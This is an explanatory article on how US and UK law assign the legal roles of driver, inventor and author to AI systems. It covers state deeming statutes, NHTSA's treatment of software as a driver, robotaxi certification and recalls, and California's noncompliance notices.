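# What changes when regulation names an AI system as the driver, inventor or author

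## What a legal role such as driver, inventor or author does

In law, "driver", "inventor" and "author" are roles, and whoever holds one takes on the duties, penalties, permissions and rights that statutes and courts attach to it. Lawmakers wrote these roles with people in mind. Software now drives some cars with nobody at the wheel, and AI systems help produce inventions, texts and pictures, so regulators, legislatures and courts have had to decide who or what holds the role when software does the work. A designation is a rule or ruling that decides this. In 2016, for example, the US road-safety regulator wrote to Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" under certain vehicle standards. In the DABUS cases, nearly every court refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent application.

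It is tempting to read a designation as a finding about the machine: that it really drives, or does not really invent. That reading misses most of what a designation does. Many separate rules share one role word, and a change in who counts as the driver can change the outcome under each of them. The rules answer five questions:

1. Who has to perform the required acts?
2. Who is eligible for the role, and who needs a licence to hold it?
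3. Whom does the state punish for a breach?
4. Who compensates the victims?
5. Who receives any right that comes with the role?

When a human drives, the answer to the first four questions is usually the same person, so few people notice that the questions are separate.

### A driver and an inventor

Suppose a woman drives her own car through a red light in Texas and injures another motorist. The Texas Legislature's *Traffic-Control Signals in General* (2024) requires the "operator" of a vehicle facing a steady red signal to stop at the marked line. The Legislature's *Texas Transportation Code* defines an operator as "a person who drives or has physical control of a vehicle", so she had the duty to stop. She also had a duty to hold a driver's licence, since the Legislature's *License Required* (2024) bars a person from operating a motor vehicle on a highway without one.

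The punishment is set out in a different chapter, the general provisions of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. A person who fails to do what the traffic rules require commits an offence, normally a misdemeanour with a fine of between $1 and $200. The fine resolves the driver's offence against the state but does not compensate the person she hit.

For that, the injured motorist sues her for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by conduct less careful than the law requires. The red light helps the claim because of a rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs. Under that rule, a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Excuses include physical incapacity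 and reasonable care in trying to comply. New York Appellate Digest's *The Evidence Demonstrated Defendant Did Not Stop for a Red Light* reports that a New York appeals court applied the doctrine to a collision much like this one and held that the injured driver should win without a trial. In some other states, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, a traffic violation is only evidence that the driver may have been careless.

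The money will probably come from an insurer. Texas requires anyone who operates a vehicle to have insurance or an equivalent, and the financial-responsibility chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* sets the minimum cover at $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in one collision and $25,000 for property damage. An owner's policy must also cover anyone who drives the car with the owner's permission. If the woman had borrowed the car, she would still have had to stop and pay the fine herself, but the owner's insurer could have paid the victim.

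The answers can differ even when no software is involved, and AI systems widen these existing gaps. In Texas, an owner or employer who knowingly lets a driver break the traffic rules commits a separate offence. Most states treat a red-light camera ticket as a civil matter and collect the penalty without adding points to the driver's licence, according to *Red light running*, a guide from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers.

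The fifth question is the main one for inventors, though it hardly arises for drivers, whose role consists mostly of burdens. In the US Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior Univ. v. Roche* (2011), a researcher, Holodniy, had worked on a technique for measuring HIV, and federal money had paid for some of Stanford's research on it. He had also signed an agreement with a company, Cetus. When Stanford sued Roche for infringing its patents, Roche replied that the Cetus agreement had made it a co-owner. Stanford relied on a statute about federally funded research to argue that Holodniy had had no rights to give away. The Court sided with Roche, holding that US patent law since 1790 has started from the premise that rights in an invention belong to the inventor, who can then transfer them in writing. An employer does not get those rights merely by being the employer,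 and the funding statute did not change that.

Ownership of a US patent thus starts with an inventor. Universities and companies hold most of the valuable patents, but they do so because a human signed over the rights. Without a human inventor, nobody can make the first transfer, even if it is clear which company paid for the work. Copyright ownership similarly starts with the author.

### Treating software as a driver without making it a person

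Lawmakers often give someone or something a role that does not literally fit. They usually do this with a deeming provision, a clause that requires courts to treat something as true for a stated purpose, whether or not it is. Texas has a similar rule that gives a person riding an animal on a roadway the rights and duties of a vehicle's operator, except those that by their nature cannot apply.

How far such a fiction extends is a standard problem in legal interpretation, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Fowler v HMRC* (2020) illustrates. Fowler was a diver, resident in South Africa, who worked in British waters. The courts assumed that he was an employee. British tax law treats employed seabed divers as self-employed because they commonly paid their own costs and Parliament wanted them to have the more generous expenses rules. Under a tax treaty, Britain could tax income from employment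 there, but only South Africa could tax the profits of a self-employed South African resident. Fowler argued that if he was self-employed for British income tax, he was also self-employed under the treaty. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the fiction governed how Britain taxed an employed diver and that he was still an employee under the treaty.

The judgment collects guidance from earlier cases. A court should identify the purposes of the fiction and the people between whom it is meant to operate, and apply it that far, but not where its effects would clearly fall outside those purposes. It should avoid unjust or absurd results unless clear language compels them. But it should also accept the consequences that would inevitably follow if the fiction were real, and not let the imagination "boggle" at them, as Lord Asquith put it. The court admitted that these instructions can conflict,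 and they do not bind American judges. Still, they are a reason to look for the purpose of any clause that calls software a driver.

Texas has defined the operator of an automated vehicle in two ways, and the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) prints both. Under the old wording, the owner of an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human supervising it) counted as the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws. The owner therefore had the operator's duties under those laws, although the system itself counted as licensed. Since 1 September 2025, the system has been the operator whenever it is engaged, "including for purposes of assessing compliance". Because "including" is wider than "solely", there is room to argue about whether the system is also the operator in, say, a negligence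 suit.

Even the wider wording does not make the software a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. The general definitions in the Texas code still limit "person" to individuals, firms, partnerships, associations and corporations, and only a person can commit a traffic offence. An engaged driving system can therefore be the operator of a vehicle that runs a red light, but the state cannot convict it. The legislature instead made the ticket go to the vehicle's owner or, for a vehicle running under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation.

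*Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) describes a family of orthodox views, one of which counts anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty as a legal person. The Texas clause looks awkward on that view, because it appears to place the duty to stop on software, which would make the software a legal person. Kurki prefers to treat personhood as a bundle of separable elements, including the capacity to own property, protection against being owned, standing in court, the power to make contracts and responsibility for wrongs. Something can hold one element without the rest. In a grim precedent, American slave law denied enslaved people personhood for most purposes but held them liable as persons under criminal law. The bundle view fits the driving statutes better, because a driving system in Texas has at most a small part of one element. It owns nothing, cannot sue and is itself someone's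 property. Giving AI systems the larger bundle is a separate proposal, and no driving statute needs it.

### Where the money comes from

Because software owns nothing, the answer to the fourth question is always somebody else. A negligence claim requires proof that some human or company was careless. Product liability requires the makers and sellers of a defective product to pay for the harm the defect causes. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The defendant pays because the law holds them responsible for the activity or thing that caused the harm. The last two overlap, since product claims are often strict, though a claim that a product's design was defective can depend on much the same evidence as a negligence claim.

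The possible defendants are the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer is the firm that builds or trains the AI system; driving law usually calls it the manufacturer. The deployer, such as a robotaxi fleet operator, puts the system to work. The user rides in it, prompts it or uses it in some other way. A single firm can be both developer and deployer, and a private buyer of a self-driving car would be both deployer and user.

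With cars, the choice of defendant also depends on how much driving the human was supposed to do. Most statutes measure this on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system has no limit on conditions. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems.

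The line between Levels 3 and 4 causes the most legal trouble because software drives a Level 3 car, but a human still has a job to do. Texas used to exclude Level 3 systems from its definition by requiring systems to handle their own failures. The 2025 act includes them. As worded, it makes the software the operator of a Level 3 car while engaged, but the clause about who receives the ticket covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. Those provisions don't settle who gets the ticket when a Level 3 system runs a red light.

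### Four choices, and why alignment depends on them

A lawmaker who has to fit an AI system into an existing role can name the software or a company, keep a human in the role, or leave it empty.

Naming the software directly answers the first question and usually the second, since nobody needs a driving licence if the machine is the driver. It does little for the others, because software cannot pay a fine or own a patent. A second rule has to assign the consequences to someone, as the Texas citation clause does. Britain has chosen to name a company, the authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. A company can pay a fine and can lose its permission to operate. The difficulty is choosing the right company when one firm wrote the software and another runs the cars.

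Keeping a human in the role is the conservative choice, and patent law has mostly made it. This works well if the human does what the role describes. Otherwise, someone is held responsible for conduct they could not control or claims credit for work they did not do.

A legal role can be left empty by oversight. As of mid-2024, according to NBC Bay Area, police in California could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because the law required them to issue the ticket to a driver and there was none. A role can also be left empty deliberately. If a picture has no author, nobody owns the copyright and anyone may copy it, which some people would consider a good result. The effect of leaving a role empty depends on whether the role carries duties, as a driver's does, or rights, as an author's does.

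This matters for alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend and as the law and other people's interests require. Stopping at red lights is a small example. A ticket gives a human driver a reason to brake earlier next time, but it gives a driving system none, so the system will go on misjudging the same junction until somebody changes the software. A legal duty therefore improves the system's behaviour only if it falls on someone who can change the software or put pressure on someone else to change it.

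In Texas, the owner of a private self-driving car gets the ticket when the software breaks a traffic rule, and would pay at most $200 under the general penalty. The owner cannot retrain the software and can only complain, stop using the feature or pay. By contrast, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs an authorisation. To get it, the company must certify that its vehicles can reach a stable stop if the driving system fails, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. If the department later finds a vehicle unsafe and likely to cause serious injury, it must give the company notice and a reasonable period to correct the fault. The company must then explain the correction, for instance by identifying specific adjustments to the driving system, or else lose the authorisation or accept restrictions on it.

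That second duty concerns the software much more directly. The deployer still bears it, though, and a fleet operator that buys its driving system from another firm can adjust the software only as far as its contract with the developer allows.

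## Software as the driver under US vehicle safety standards

The 2016 letter to Google was about how a car must be built, which is mainly a federal matter in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces more than 60 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards on equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and seat belts, while state law governs who may drive and who gets a ticket. Calling software the driver under the federal standards therefore affects what equipment a car needs, but does not give the software a licence or make it liable.

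Google had designed a car without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal because it thought passengers might use them to override the software and make the car less safe. US vehicle safety standards assumed a human driver, almost always at the front left, and many required some device to be within the driver's reach or sight. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how it could certify its car under these standards.

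### Three readings of "driver"

Federal regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in Google's car would fit that description. In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) considered three readings that Google had proposed. The first treated "driver" as meaningless for such a car, so any provision mentioning a driver would not apply. The second took the word to mean the self-driving system. The third treated the left front seat as the driver's position, even though the person sitting there could not control anything.

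Google mostly asked NHTSA to treat the software as the driver in rules about operating the car, and the passenger in the left front seat, who could see an ordinary dashboard light, as the driver in rules about showing warnings. NHTSA refused to switch between the two. It reasoned that a passenger with no means of steering could not be the driver, and that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is more reasonably "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The agency made an exception for rules that mention the driver only to indicate a location, so Google could follow custom and read "driver's side" as the left side.

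Treating software as the driver stretches the definition somewhat, because software is not a seated occupant. NHTSA answered that the definition is essentially about whoever controls the steering. That fairly describes the definition's purpose but not its wording, and the agency applied the wording of other provisions much more strictly.

If NHTSA had treated "driver" as meaningless for Google's car, the rules on warnings and controls would not have applied to it. Because the agency named the software as the driver instead, those rules stayed in force, and Google still had to show that the required information reached the software. The agency added in a footnote that it considered the AI driver to be "motor vehicle equipment", the legal category that covers parts such as tyres and lamps. The driver was therefore also a regulated product with a manufacturer.

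### Brakes, dashboards and headlamps

Naming the software as the driver immediately solved a few problems. For example, Standard No. 207 requires a driver's seat in every vehicle, which software does not need. For most provisions, though, NHTSA warned that this did not "end the inquiry", because Google still had to show that the software met a requirement written for a human.

Standard No. 135 states that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its software would apply the brakes electronically and meet all the performance requirements. NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver, but observed that it had "neither feet nor hands" and concluded that the car would not comply. An interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot contradict its plain language, so the agency would have to amend the standard to allow the design.

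Google did better with Standard No. 101, on controls and displays. The standard requires certain controls to be "operable by" the driver and certain warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. Neither phrase mentions a part of the body, and NHTSA accepted that the controls could be operable by the software and the warnings visible to it. But NHTSA had no test for whether something is visible to a computer, and it would not treat the car as compliant until it had one.

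Both difficulties arose under Standard No. 108, on lighting. Drivers must be able to switch between high and low beams by a simple movement of the "hand or foot", which software cannot do. Turn signals must cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and the driver must also be able to cancel them with a manual control. Google explained that its signals cancelled according to the position of the steering rack, which the steering wheel moves in an ordinary car. NHTSA thought this matched the intent of the self-cancelling requirement, but it could not interpret the standard as allowing a car without the manual control. It also had no way to test how the software performed these tasks.

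NHTSA gave Google the definition of "driver" it had asked for, but Google still could not certify its car. NHTSA suggested that Google apply for exemptions while the agency considered changing the standards.

### Why the manufacturer's duties did not move

Car manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles rather than getting each model approved before sale. NHTSA typically checks compliance by buying new vehicles and testing them. In a later notice, NHTSA (2020) explained that the governing statute, the Safety Act, imposes two separate requirements. The vehicle must comply with every applicable standard, and the manufacturer must take reasonable care when certifying it and may not issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false or misleading.

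Both duties concern the manufacturer's own conduct, and neither depends on who is driving. The standards use the word "driver" to help describe the car, for example by requiring a lamp where the driver can see it or a switch where the driver can reach it. A new reading of the word can change what the manufacturer has to build, but the manufacturer still has to build it and vouch for it. When the letter became public, Anthony Foxx, then the US transportation secretary, called the interpretation "significant" but said the burden of proving compliance remained on manufacturers, according to IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver*.

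The 2020 notice also withdrew part of the letter. In 2016 NHTSA had assumed that a manufacturer could not certify a car unless the agency could run its own test on it. That was a major restriction on design. The standard test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so a car without a steering wheel cannot take the test, however stable the car is. In December 2020 NHTSA decided that it had misread the Safety Act. A manufacturer may rely on other evidence, such as simulations or engineering analysis, if it acts in good faith and with reasonable care.

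This removed the obstacle that Google had met under the controls-and-displays standard, where the only thing missing was a test. It did not help with the brakes, because the standard requires a foot control, and the notice itself gives the brake pedal as an example of required equipment. It left in place the reading of "driver" as the software. It also made the developer's own evidence more important, because when the agency cannot repeat a test, it has to judge whether the company's analysis was careful, and outsiders may never see that analysis.

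### Rules for cars without controls

NHTSA wrote in 2016 that it would consider updating the definition of "driver". In its later rules, it has mostly avoided the question by basing requirements on whether the vehicle has controls a person could use.

The change began in March 2022, when NHTSA published a rule on occupant protection. The rule amended 13 standards, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Most of the changes concerned seat belts, airbags and other crash protection, and the rule exempted vehicles designed to carry no people from occupant-protection requirements. It also defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls positioned so that an occupant can use them for sustained, real-time steering or speed control, whether or not anyone is using them.

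The proposals of 2026 build on that definition:

| Standard | Present requirement | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls | Date of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | A display of the gear position in the driver's view | No display required | March 2026 |
| No. 103, defrosting | A system to defrost and demist the windscreen | Standard would not apply | March 2026 |
| No. 104, wipers | A system to wipe and wash the windscreen | Standard would not apply | March 2026 |
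| No. 110, tyres | An information placard on the driver's side | Placard may go on the left side | April 2026 |
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control for the service brakes | No hand or foot control required; same stopping distances | June 2026 |

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that the gear display exists to stop a human driver from choosing the wrong gear or forgetting which gear the car is in. An automated driving system already has that information and does the shifting itself, so the display would prevent no errors. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the placard rule only needs new wording, because a car with no driver's seat has no obvious driver's side.

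These proposals come close to Google's first reading, in which provisions about a driver do not apply when there is no human driver. But NHTSA is reviewing the standards one at a time and asking whether each requirement still has a purpose. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced that the agency would drop the requirement for a brake pedal, which a software driver cannot use, but keep the stopping distances that cars must meet, with different test procedures.

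The proposed exceptions depend on a vehicle's hardware. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals would still need wipers and a gear display, even if software does all the driving. This is cautious because a person might one day drive it, and it spares the agency from deciding who is driving at any given moment.

None of these changes appears to be final. NHTSA began eight rulemakings in the year to September 2026, and Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until that work is complete. NHTSA did publish 14 final rules in June, but these were meant to remove obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), another law firm's overview. In October, the agency proposed changes to the lighting standard. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To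 Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that the draft covers vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals and would allow optional cyan lamps that show when software is driving.

The definition of "driver" also appears unchanged. Federal regulations still describe an occupant behind the steering control, and the 2026 proposals would make their changes without amending that wording. Treating the software as the driver therefore still depends on a letter that NHTSA limited to the facts of Google's design and reserved the right to revoke.

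### Exemptions, and a company that did not ask for one

A company that cannot meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two main kinds. Special exemptions cover a short list of purposes, such as research and demonstrations. General exemptions allow a company to sell vehicles or deploy them commercially. To get a general exemption, a company must meet one of four statutory grounds. One is that the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

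In April 2025 NHTSA opened its special exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to vehicles built in the United States. From 2016 through 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems. In August 2025 it granted the first demonstration exemption for vehicles built in the country to Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and the company had earlier certified that it met the standards as built. NHTSA closed its inquiry into that certification when it granted the exemption.

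Exemptions give the regulator some control over the software that the equipment standards do not. NHTSA can attach conditions to a general exemption, and since June 2025 it has planned to put the operating conditions for automated vehicles in a separate authorisation that it can revise. A company might start with a small, slow service in one area and get permission to expand as its system improves, and the agency can change the terms when safety problems arise. The company therefore has a commercial reason to show that its system drives well, since it needs permission to grow. These conditions do not apply to a company that certifies full compliance with the standards.

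Tesla took that second course with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them under all applicable standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day. According to the case record, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the vehicles have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on its judgment that certain standards are "inapplicable" to the Cybercab.

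Google had made much the same argument to NHTSA in 2015. But Google asked the agency before certifying anything, while Tesla put its cars on the road first, as self-certification allows.

On 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one request concerns how the car meets the brake standard's requirement for a foot control. Others concern the mirrors, the turn signals and whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. Temporary controls might allow a vehicle to meet the wording of a standard, but other rules forbid manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got an extension to 30 October, and replied. The public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information.

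Tesla's arguments may be stronger than outsiders can tell, but the brake standard is a problem for it. NHTSA decided in a 2016 letter that a car driven by software did not comply with the foot-control requirement as written, and the 2020 notice changed only the agency's position on testing. The proposal to drop the requirement also suggests that NHTSA thinks it applies now. Tesla could reply that the letter was limited to Google's car and that the proposal merely clarifies the position. As of early November, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

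### Defects and recalls

A car that meets every safety standard may still drive badly. The revised brake standard would require that a vehicle be able to stop when its software commands it to, but not that the software give the command when a child steps into the road. NHTSA is working on separate performance requirements for automated driving. Until it finishes them, its main power over how the software drives comes from the law on defects.

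A manufacturer must keep its vehicles and equipment free of safety-related defects. If a defect emerges or a product fails to meet a standard, the manufacturer must notify the owners and provide a remedy, even when the failure is small. For example, Ford has asked to be excused from notifying owners and fixing almost 15,000 vans whose turn signals have a lens area of 6,313 square millimetres instead of the required 7,500, according to PRIA's *Ford Begs*, a summary of the company's petition.

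These duties do not depend on who counts as the driver. If an automated driving system speeds past a school, the speeding may itself be a defect in the product, whereas a human driver's speeding usually has nothing to do with a defect in the car. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The agency opened a review in October, and its file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition, and the allegation remains unproven. The procedure lets a member of the public ask a federal regulator to examine how software drives before anyone gets hurt.

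The defect rules also cover equipment that manufacturers are no longer required to fit. In its proposal on wipers and defrosters, NHTSA (2026) noted that an automated vehicle still needs a clear view of the road. If a company fails to monitor its vehicles' sensors, or to clear dirt and ice from them, that could be a safety defect. The proposal would remove the specific rule about a clean windscreen, and a general duty to keep the vehicle safe would cover the sensors.

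A general duty is harder to enforce, because the regulator first has to learn that something is wrong. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Before that, it learned of them haphazardly, often from the press or the police. In 2025 it narrowed the rules to focus on the crashes most likely to need its attention, though companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. Crash reports will not reveal every dangerous behavior, because a car can pass a stopped school bus many times before it hits a child.

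In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles because its software could drive them past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin had recorded a series of similar violations. For a human driver, this is a traffic offence, but federal law treated it as a product defect. Although Jaguar built the cars, Waymo was responsible for the defect because it built the driving system, which counts as equipment, the category NHTSA had mentioned in its footnote to Google.

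Waymo, which wrote the software, had the legal duty to fix the defect, and its remedy was a software update. Because it runs its own fleet, it could install the update without waiting for thousands of owners to visit a garage, and it had done so in November, before it filed the recall. The Austin school district still reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation.

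## Software as the driver under US state traffic law

States write and enforce traffic rules, so a car that passes a stopped school bus in Austin breaks Texas law regardless of how federal regulators view its software. Several states have adopted deeming provisions, which treat an automated driving system as the driver under these rules. The provisions look similar, but only some name a person or company to receive the ticket. If a provision names no one, the duty to stop at a red light may fall on the software, which the state cannot fine.

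### How the statutes are worded

The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* makes an engaged driving system the driver or operator "for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. It exempts the system from the state's chapter on driving licences. It also treats the system as performing electronically every physical act the law requires of a driver. A similar clause in the federal brake standard might have answered NHTSA's objection that Google's software had no feet.

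Arizona then identifies someone to cite. Before a car can run without a human driver, someone must file a written statement with the state's transportation department. The filer acknowledges that the car can obey traffic laws, that it will reach a safe state if the driving system fails, and that the filer "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car breaks the rules. The statute does not require the filer to be the developer, so a fleet operator could sign the statement and would then receive the tickets for software that another firm wrote.

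The filing requirement covers only cars that run without a human driver. Arizona also allows automated driving with a licensed human ready to take over, and the system is the driver in those cars too while it is engaged. Nobody has to file a statement accepting tickets for those cars, and the section does not specify who should receive the tickets.

Florida's provision is broader but has more gaps. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) deems an engaged system the operator for the whole traffic chapter, "unless the context otherwise requires". The section names no person who can be cited in the system's place. It also bars local governments from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on automated vehicles. It does require robotaxi networks to carry insurance, so an injured person can seek compensation from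 an insurer even if the state has nobody to punish.

The Texas Legislature's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017) named the driving system's owner as the operator. That owner need not be the car's owner, because car buyers often get only a licence to use the software while the developer keeps the title. If the developer counts as the system's owner for this reason, the 2017 wording made it answerable for traffic violations in a private customer's car. The 2025 act made the system the operator and sends a private driverless car's ticket to the car's owner, so developers no longer carry that duty, if they ever did.

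Under the Alabama Legislature's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024), an automated driving system is the operator only while it is engaged and solely responsible for the driving, someone is operating and maintaining it as the manufacturer intended, and the vehicle has not prompted a human to intervene.

The maintenance condition is sensible because an owner who lets the sensors get filthy should not be able to blame the software. But the section does not specify who or what becomes the operator when the condition is not met. A court would probably treat the person in the driver's seat as the operator, but if the car is empty, there might be no operator. An officer at the roadside also cannot check the service history. And because the manufacturer decides what proper maintenance is, stricter instructions would make its software count as the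 operator in fewer situations.

The condition about requests to intervene creates a problem during a handover. The system stops being the operator as soon as it issues the request, though it may still be steering, and a person who has been reading needs several seconds to look up and understand the traffic situation. If the car runs a red light in those seconds, any responsibility for the violation falls on the human.

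### One red light in four states

The table shows how Arizona, Florida, Texas and California would handle an empty robotaxi running a red light in front of a police officer. The amounts come from the states' ordinary traffic penalties, before surcharges and court costs.

| State | Who is the driver? | Who receives the paper? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The driving system | Whoever filed the written statement | At most $250 |
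| Florida | The driving system | The section names nobody | $158 for a human; uncertain for a robotaxi |
| Texas | The driving system | The company holding the state authorisation | $1 to $200 |
| California | No provision names the software | The manufacturer of the driving technology | No set fine |

Ticketing a self-driving car is hardest for an officer in Florida, where the statute names the software as the operator. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the context requires a court to treat the company as the operator, because fining software makes no sense. The company could reasonably reply that the legislature chose the software and that courts should not extend a penalty to someone the statute leaves out. A red-light camera would make the case easier, since Florida sends those notices to the vehicle's registered owner. Whether anyone pays may depend on whether the violation was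 recorded by a camera or seen by an officer.

California has never deemed the software the driver. Its 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The operator of a robotaxi could therefore be the passenger who pressed the start button, an employee at the depot or the company itself. Police did not use the definition to ticket any of them.

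Even where someone does pay a fine, the amounts were meant for individuals. Human drivers also get points on their licences for repeated violations and can lose the right to drive if they collect enough, which matters more than the fine. Arizona removes that threat for software by exempting it from licensing. The Arizona section lets the transportation department stop a company that has not filed its paperwork, but gives it no similar power over a company whose cars keep running red lights. Texas's authorisations and California's permits come closest to a driving licence for a fleet.

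### California's notices

In September 2025, two police officers looking for impaired drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make a U-turn beneath a no-U-turn sign. They turned on their lights and the car pulled over. When one of them walked up, a Waymo employee spoke through the car's speaker, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The officers let the car go without a ticket, and the department later joked that its citation books had no box for "robot".

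The San Bruno stop made the gap famous, but it was already well known. The Washington Times (2025) had reported in March that robotaxis in California could get parking tickets but not tickets for moving violations. In 2024 the state had passed Assembly Bill 1777 to close the gap, but its main provisions did not take effect until 1 July 2026, nine months after the stop.

Since that date, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". A California Department of Motor Vehicles memo, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If the officer did not stop the car, the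 notice goes to the company's address.

The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer reasonably believed the driving endangered people, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Missing either deadline can lead the DMV to restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the notices cover driving into active emergency scenes as well as ordinary moving violations, such as running red lights and failing to yield to pedestrians.

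The violation itself carries no automatic fine. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* notes that the law does not set specific financial or criminal penalties for the companies. A human who runs a red light in California pays a base fine of $100, which surcharges raise to nearly $500, so a company pays less than a person for the same act.

The notice is more useful than a ticket for improving software, though, because it goes to the manufacturer of the driving technology, which can change how the cars drive. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added a definition of "end user" to separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from those of owners, lessees and passengers. If companies start selling driverless cars to private buyers in California, the notice for running a red light should therefore go to the technology's manufacturer, whereas in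 Texas the buyer would get the ticket.

The other advantage is that the regulator can learn more from each notice. A ticket for a human driver mostly records one person's mistake, but a fleet runs on shared software, so a notice about one car may be evidence about many others. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV can follow up with a new power to send companies a "Preliminary Information Notice", which requires them to supply information about traffic violations or risky behaviour. The department can also revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk of injury or an imminent hazard.

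The DMV gets this information from the company that has the most to lose from it, which is a weakness. The main safeguard is the permit sanction for late reporting. The DMV does not appear to have published a count of the notices issued since July. Without one, nobody outside the department and the companies can tell how often police use the notices, whether the same violations recur, or whether any notice has led to a software change.

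### Blocking first responders

Traffic tickets are poorly suited to some robotaxi failures. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may not have committed a moving violation, but it can do more harm than one that runs a red light on an empty street. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. In December, a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars across the city, and responders who tried to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes both incidents. The bill would impose financial penalties for such delays.

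According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's April 2026 rules require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. These duties fall directly on the company and make sense whoever the driver is. An empty car may not understand a police officer's wave to turn round, as a human taxi driver would, so the law requires the company to have someone available to take the officer's call.

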